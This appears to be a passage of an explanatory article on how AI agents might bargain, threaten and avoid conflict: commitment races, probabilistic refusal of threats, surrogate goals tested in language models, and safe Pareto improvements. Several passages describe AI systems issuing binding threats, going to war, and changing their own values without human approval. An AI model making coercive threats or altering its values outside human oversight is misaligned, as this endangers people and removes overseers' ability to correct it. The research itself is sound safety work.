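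Two agents that refuse all threats can also destroy each other if they disagree about what a threat is. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war. Ana's and Ben's agents clashed over the same two rules in the $100 example, although both would have done better under either proposal than with no deal.

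### Giving in just often enough

An agent can limit its losses by sometimes giving in to a threat, as long as the other side still doesn't gain by threatening it. The idea comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposes in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than it would under a fair one.

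The example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with four rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the other player insists on a deal in which it defects once and the agent always cooperates, giving the agent 9 and the other player 14. The agent should refuse, or others will offer it the same deal. But it could accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other player 11. The other player would have received 12 from the fair deal, in which both always cooperate, so it gains nothing by claiming to have a different idea of fairness.

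A reader suggested that each side should get what the other considers its fair share. If the agent thinks a fair split is 12 each, and the other player thinks it is 11 for the agent and 13 for itself, the agent would get 11 and the other player 12. This is better for both than 10 and 11. But each side could then reduce the other's payoff without reducing its own, so even a slight wish to hurt the other would spoil the result.

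Yudkowsky later used chance to deal with take-it-or-leave-it demands. Let f be the threatener's payoff from a fair deal, g its payoff if the target gives in, and k its payoff if the target refuses and there is a conflict. If the target gives in with probability p, the threatener's average payoff is

pg + (1 − p)k.

The threat doesn't pay if this average is less than f, so p must be less than

(f − k)/(g − k).

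Suppose Ana offers Ben $4 out of $10, and both get nothing if he refuses. He thinks $5 each is fair. Here f is 5, g is 6 and k is 0, so he accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Ana gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to make a fair offer. Worse offers lead to more refusals:

| Ana's offer to Ben | Ben accepts with a probability just under | Ben's average payoff |
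|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

Ben would get nothing in all four cases if he flatly refused. Yudkowsky recommends going slightly further below the limit as the offer gets worse, so that Ana loses more by asking for more. The extra penalty should stay small because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

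The same formula works for Chicken. Suppose that both drivers lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, they get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2, which seems fair. If Ana commits to going straight, Ben should swerve with a probability below (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97%. At 97%, Ana averages 1.85, slightly less than she would get from the coin toss. Ben averages about −4, compared with −1 if he always swerved and −100 if he never did.

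Ben can swerve this often because a crash would be so bad for Ana, but he can rarely give in to a threat that costs her little to carry out. When Ana threatens to spend $5 to do him $60 of harm, her fair payoff is $0, and under the formula he can pay the $40 less than one time in nine. His average loss is then about $58, only slightly less than the $60 he would lose by always refusing. If doing the harm cost her nothing, he could never pay.

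The formula also doesn't define what counts as fair, and an agent that used a threat-rewarding rule to decide would still reward threats. If Ben applied the Nash solution to the $100 example, he would consider $70 a fair payoff for Ana and accept her demand every time.

### What has to be true for the policy to work

Refusing some of the time is worthwhile only if it prevents enough threats. Suppose every driver would go straight against someone who always swerves, and drivers who don't threaten Ben agree to a coin toss. If he swerves for threats 97% of the time, he does better than by always swerving as long as fewer than about half of the drivers still threaten him. If he never swerves for threats, he does better than by always swerving only if fewer than 3% threaten him.

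Other drivers also need to know his policy, which is hard to learn from his record because even after 30 drivers have gone straight against him, there is a 40% chance that he has swerved every time. A counterpart that could read an agent's code would not need the agent's record, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

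Ben also needs a good estimate of Ana's payoffs. If she would lose 10 in a crash instead of 100, he should swerve less than 80% of the time. If he wrongly assumes she would lose 100 and swerves 97% of the time, going straight earns her about 4.55 on average, more than twice the fair amount. A threatener therefore gains by exaggerating how much a conflict would hurt it. Supporters of the policy say that a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should never give in, but this carries the same risks as flat refusal.

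Other people's policies matter too if Ana can't tell which targets will give in. Suppose that half of the people she meets will always accept $4 out of $10. The others must then accept less than two-thirds of the time to make her demand unprofitable. If five out of six people always accept, the rest can't make it unprofitable even by always refusing. A comment on Yudkowsky's 2013 post makes a similar point, that the penalty for unfairness must outweigh what threateners gain from a few exploitable agents.

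### Threateners that cannot adapt

Some demands come from things that can't respond to incentives. Imagine Ben has to divide $10 with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. He can take $1 or leave both with nothing. If he takes the $1, the rock gets more than a thinking opponent would get by making a fair offer.

Supporters of probabilistic refusal say that Ben should treat the rock like anyone else who demands $9, and accept with a probability just under 5/9. Otherwise, other agents would have a reason to become as inflexible as the rock, or to send a representative with no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they instruct customer service staff to turn complaints away.

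But if a boulder rolls toward Ben's car, he should swerve. Nobody sent it to make drivers swerve, so avoiding it won't bring more boulders. Supporters of the policy accept this and would refuse to give in only when someone created the danger to influence the target. To apply this distinction, Ben has to know how the danger arose, which is hard to tell when the other car has no steering wheel.

Refusing an inflexible threatener does not change that threatener's behavior. Refusal helps only if it discourages other threateners, so it is a pure loss if nobody else could have anticipated the refusal or will learn of it.

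### Commitment races

A threatener may try to get around any policy of refusal by committing before the target does. If Ana visibly throws out her steering wheel while Ben is still deciding, his best response is to swerve. Kokotajlo calls the resulting contest to commit first a "commitment race".

Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about the expected consequences of their actions are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Such agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows little about the others. For example, if two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs a day to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands on the same day, even though the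 two demands can't both be met.

You can commit first without acting earlier, as long as the other side's choice depends on yours and yours doesn't depend on theirs. In Chicken, Ben can wear a blindfold so that Ana gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. If she can't see the blindfold and throws the wheel out anyway, they may crash.

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make binding commitments more easily than people do, and thinks some may fear retaliation less. Hammond and colleagues add that a threat may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate the threat to an AI agent. A false alarm could then lead to disaster. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but considered the stakes high enough to study them.

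Yudkowsky replies that agents have a reason to race to commit only if others give in to whoever commits first. If Ana demands $6 out of $10, Ben accepts with a probability just under 5/6 regardless of when she committed, so she gains nothing by committing early. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he cannot derive this behavior from first principles.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) objects that this reply assumes Ana will adapt to Ben's policy. Ben refuses to adapt to hers because she could then exploit him. Ana can reason the same way, expecting many people to give in if her demand doesn't depend on what they do. Each hopes the other will adapt, and it is unclear why Ana should be the one who does.

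There may still be reasons to expect more fairness than aggression. DiGiovanni notes that fewer agents will accept unfair demands than fair ones, which makes unfair demands riskier. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But this is not guaranteed, since an agent with unusual goals or beliefs might consider the risk of an unfair demand worthwhile.

Some decision theorists hope to avoid races by making agents "updateless". An updateless agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned certain facts, so it can wait and later act as if it had committed early. But as DiGiovanni points out, two agents that both ignore what they learn about each other's demands are in effect choosing at the same time. In the version of Chicken above, going straight is better for any driver who is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve, so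 if both drivers start out 96% sure, they both go straight and crash.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure from others by committing before simulating them. The writer soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might keep slightly incompatible commitments from causing a disaster. Another proposal is to require a delay before commitments become binding, so that agents can withdraw them after seeing what others have declared. The delay could cause new races, which the rules would also have to manage.

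### Incompatible ideas of fairness

Even agents that want to be fair may disagree about what fairness requires. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. They could reasonably favor Bach for its highest total, Stravinsky for its equal payoffs, or a coin toss between the two, which gives the highest product of average payoffs (3 and 1.5).

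Stastny and colleagues trained learning agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the paired agents usually cooperated. They had more trouble in a repeated version of the concert game and in a new version of the Coin Game where full cooperation benefits one player more than the other. In these two games, performance fell slightly when both agents followed the same principle and sharply when they followed different ones. In the new Coin Game, some agents also punished partners with a different idea of fairness, mistaking them for cheats.

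The researchers then gave some agents a set of acceptable principles. If its partner is following a different principle, such an agent tries another from its set, and it punishes only real cheating. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable principle in common. But a partner that accepts only its favorite principle can exploit an agent that accepts either one, because the flexible agent will end up following that favorite.

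These results show that disagreement about fairness can cause breakdowns even without extortion. They don't show how the agents would respond to threats, because nobody in the concert game gains by failing to coordinate. The agents also chose from a short list of principles that the researchers had written, and they knew each other's payoffs. Real counterparts may have reasons to hide their preferences.

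People's ideas of fairness also vary. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, cites research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers among Western university students were usually 42–48%, but those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems trained differently could likewise learn different standards, including commitments to reject unfair offers. Negotiating over which standard to use may just recreate the problem, because each standard favors someone. Torges suggests that developers may find it easier to agree on a standard before they know whom it would favor.

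Probabilistic refusal reduces the losses from honest disagreement. Suppose again that Ana's agent demands $70, while Ben's thinks about $58 is fair for her. If carrying out her threat costs her nothing, Ben's agent can accept just under 5/6 of the time. Ben then gets about $18 on average instead of losing $40. But the talks still fail about one time in six, and they could fail far more often when the two sides negotiate over many issues and disagree more. If Ben's agent revised its idea of fairness after each failure, others could shift that idea in their favor by refusing its offers.

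Agents can also leave room for compromise. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky suggests that each side start with its own idea of a fair deal, such as 100 for each, and then accept a series of outcomes worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If their ideas of fairness are not too far apart, the two series should meet at a deal that is better than conflict.

DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, that could use this procedure. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if the alternative is a damaging conflict. With the procedure, Friendly would have less to fear from disagreement and might demand more, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands if Clippy joins, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) considers ways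 to make conflict less damaging without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

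## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Any policy of refusing threats leaves some chance that the threatener will carry out the threat. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make carried-out threats harmless, while accepting that agents will still make threats and sometimes give in to them.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

A surrogate goal is one that an agent adopts so that others will direct their threats at it instead of at something the agent or its owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the center, which studies conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

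Suppose Ana threatens to spend $5 to do $100 of damage to Ben's shop unless he pays her $40. Ben's agent gives in nine times out of ten, and Ana carries out the threat the other time. On average, Ben pays her $36 and loses another $10 to damage.

Ben now also gives his agent the goal of stopping Ana from burning her own money. He doesn't care whether she burns it, but his agent responds to a threat to burn $4 exactly as it would to the $5 threat against the shop. Ana prefers the new threat because it costs her less to carry out.

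| | Ana threatens the shop | Ana threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ben's agent gives in | 90% | 90% |
| Ben's average payment to Ana | $36 | $36 |
| Ben's average loss from carried-out threats | $10 | $0 |
| Ana's average gain | $35.50 | $35.60 |

A smaller discount would also work if Ana were sure the agent cared about the burned money. DiGiovanni suggests that a larger discount could compensate threateners for the risk that the agent doesn't care.

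The agent must keep giving in as often as before, even though refusing no longer puts the shop at risk. If it gave in to the new threat only half the time, Ana would average $18 and go back to threatening the shop.

The agent must also avoid attracting new threateners. Anyone with $4 can burn it, including people who can't damage the shop, and giving in to all of them would make Ben easier to extort. The agent's response therefore has to depend on what the threatener could otherwise have done to Ben.

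### Threats still pay

Surrogate goals remove the damage from threats but not the reward for making them. Ben still pays $36 on average, and Ana gets that money only because she could have damaged his shop. She has as much reason as before to acquire the means to damage it. The ROSE value, by contrast, limits what a threatener can earn from some kinds of threat.

DiGiovanni considers it an advantage that these designs preserve each side's bargaining power. If Ben's agent demanded more than before, it could cause more conflicts, and if it demanded less, others could exploit it. Ana also has no reason to resist a change that doesn't make her worse off. But if both sides buy weapons to improve their bargaining positions, surrogate goals won't save them the expense.

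Ben could combine a surrogate goal with a policy of giving in less often to threats against the shop, which would give Ana a stronger reason to switch. But if she didn't notice or understand the surrogate goal, she might damage the shop more often than before.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to threats in this way. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

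The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals. Another was to train the model on examples that paired surrogate threats with its own responses to the corresponding ordinary threats. The third used separate prompts for three steps:

1. Decide whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, rewrite it as the ordinary threat.
3. Respond to the rewritten message, without any mention of surrogate goals.

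With this separation, the model decides whether to give in without knowing that no real harm is at stake. The researchers also tried a version in which a specially trained model did the rewriting.

Training and the three-step method both made the models' responses to the two kinds of threat match closely, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. A model should have behaved as it did before in 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model.

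The researchers tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied behavior. The experiment also had no real threateners, so it doesn't show that anyone would switch to the surrogate threat.

The models could only give in or refuse. A real target might also respond to a negative advertising campaign with positive advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

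### Improvements that don't depend on what would have happened

Adopting a surrogate goal can be a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept for parties that delegate their decisions to representatives, such as AI agents.

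By default, each party tells its representative to do as well as possible in the original game, G. The parties can instead agree to have their representatives play a different game, Gˢ, with fewer actions or different payoffs. This is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain that

uᵢ(Π(Gˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every party i.

Here Π(G) is the outcome the representatives would reach in G, and uᵢ is party i's true payoff. The parties need to know only how the outcomes of the two games are related, not what the representatives would do in either game.

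In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Their representatives decide whether to send an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both countries send their armies. With illustrative payoffs, the representatives then face this choice:

| | Bobbesia demands the desert | Bobbesia gives it up |
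|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands the desert | −5, −5 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland gives it up | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives would then face the same choice as before and should decide the same way. If both demand the desert, the result is a dispute between unarmed countries, worth perhaps 1 to each instead of −5. The other three outcomes are as good as before.

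This argument depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they ignore any action that is worse than some other action no matter what the other side does. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units or zero points of the payoffs.

A fixed compromise would be harder to agree on. If each country expects the other to give up the desert, each expects a payoff of 2 and will reject a deal that gives it 1. Both can accept the new instructions because each country does at least as well under them, whichever country's expectation is right.

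Two countries could also agree to simulate a war and honor the result instead of fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent. Simulating the war would save lives, but a country with a stronger army would still win more often, so each country would still have a reason to build up its army.

### Promises that others can check

Aliceland's plan works only if it can confirm that Bobbesia's representative treats a harmless dispute like a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that this requires a great deal of insight into how the representative makes decisions. Confirming it seems impossible if people are deciding for themselves.

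Their alternative is a token game, in which the parties write their moves on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect of their own, but the parties have promised in advance what they will do after each combination. Others can check whether the parties kept these promises, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments to this method. In one example, two players face a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, so the players can use it in their promises:

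| Moves | Original payoffs | Token-game payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with a probability of 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays it 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays it 4 |

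Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. The token game therefore has the same structure as the original, and the players should make the same choices. Neither does worse in any case, but two aggressive players still sometimes crash.

An outside investor could help the players avoid crashing altogether. Suppose they are playing the same game without the option to concede. Each player writes down a move, but they promise always to take one of the safe outcomes, which are worth 6 in total, and to divide the money as if they had played the written moves. If both wrote "straight", they pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9. The investor buys this right to payment in advance. If each player writes "straight" one time in six, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, and the players share the price. Both players still have the same reasons to avoid a clash as in the original game.

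To see how often safe Pareto improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player:

| Method | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Giving representatives different payoffs | 6.4% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

In about 71% of the cases where a token game with payments helped, only one player could gain, and the other would be no worse off. We also can't learn much from random payoffs about how often real disputes leave room for an improvement.

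### Programs that renegotiate

Agents can also keep their original strategies and agree on what to do if those strategies lead to conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this for programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program has a default strategy, which it follows if the other program does not renegotiate. If both programs renegotiate, each computes the outcome of both using their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

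In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One always demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Their demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands but agree to fight for control without the device, which is less destructive.

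This works only if both programs propose the same improvement, so the parties may argue about which improvement to propose. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program list several outcomes it would accept.

In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting. One slot gives the first assistant a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1, another reverses these payoffs, and a third gives each assistant 1. If they choose different slots, each gets 0. Each assistant expects the other to give way, so both insist on their favorite slot and the meeting doesn't take place.

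Now suppose each assistant lists every outcome, including lotteries between slots, that gives the other exactly 1 and itself at least 1. The only payoffs on both lists are 1 for each, so they meet in the third slot. Listing these outcomes is safe because none gives the other assistant more than it would get by giving in completely. An assistant therefore gives the other no reason to hold out, and may still get its own favorite slot.

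DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, using such a list never lowers a player's expected payoff. If everyone uses one, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the $100 example with no outside payments, this would guarantee Ben $0 instead of −$40. He would avoid the harm but could still get none of the $100. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because players who expect to get their favorite outcome may refuse to settle for less.

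The proof assumes that:

- The players choose their programs at the same time, and the programs can read each other's code.
- Players don't expect others to treat them worse for using a program that renegotiates.
- If a player adds outcomes of this safe kind to its list, it doesn't expect the others to remove any from theirs.
- The feasible outcomes vary continuously, so the programs can find the intermediate payoffs they need.
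- The rule for choosing among outcomes on all the lists never makes anyone worse off when the lists gain outcomes that are at least as good for everyone.

In a later agenda, DiGiovanni questions the beliefs this requires. An agent might judge others by a crude sign, such as whether they renegotiate at all, and bargain harder with those that do. The published program also offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates in this way, so a counterpart risks little by demanding more. DiGiovanni expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not confirmed it.

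### Higher demands when conflict is cheap

Surrogate goals face the same problem as the compromise procedure that Clippy rejected. If Ben knows that Ana will only burn her own money, he has a reason to tell his agent to refuse more often.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that a counterpart might require. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the counterpart had not participated. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not participate. For example, an agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart participates, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. It is unclear which condition counterparts would insist on.

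The order of decisions may therefore matter. If Ben adopts the surrogate goal first, an agent that cares about burned money will choose the demands, so it will have a reason to be cautious. Ben has less reason for restraint if he fixes the demands first, knowing that he will be safe from the consequences. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, and a commitment race could leave too little time for that.

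### Which improvement, and why this one?

When several safe Pareto improvements exist, the parties may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made this problem harder in their random games. Payments create more ways to improve on the original game, but also more ways to shift gains from one player to the other. The guarantee from renegotiation limits the harm from such disagreement, but it doesn't settle how to divide the remaining gains.

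Another objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Oesterheld, is that an improvement on one default strategy may still be worse than some other strategy. Ben loses $46 on average without a surrogate goal and $36 with one. But he would lose nothing if he could convince Ana that he would never pay and she responded by making no threats.

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to answer this by finding changes that improve on any strategy a player might start with. If Ben's default is to refuse every threat, he can keep refusing and add a renegotiation program that makes any resulting conflict less harmful. This depends on the same assumptions about beliefs and code as their guarantee does.

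### Rules against changing an AI system's values

Developers may forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, since unapproved changes could make it dangerous. DiGiovanni points out that such a rule could also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve one, for example during a war between AI systems that has wiped out humanity, and suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. But the system would then have to decide for itself whether a change qualified, when nobody could correct a mistake.

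An agent may not need to change its values this broadly. It only has to respond to surrogate threats the way it would to ordinary ones, as the models did with the three-step method. Developers could test and approve such a policy in advance, but counterparts would still need a way to verify it.

### Planned tests

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to keep AI systems and their developers from ruling out safe Pareto improvements by accident. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda includes plans to test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, or fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when it would clearly help. Other tests would check for errors in how models explain the concept, overconfidence about disputed questions, and failures to gather information before committing. The researchers plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations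 between agents.

A follow-up guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning*, describes how to carry out this work and what should count as a clear failure. Apart from a preliminary example, the Center on Long-Term Risk does not appear to have published any results. According to the center, the equivalent of only about two and a half people work full-time on safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni reports that, in the researchers' experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given substantial background material.
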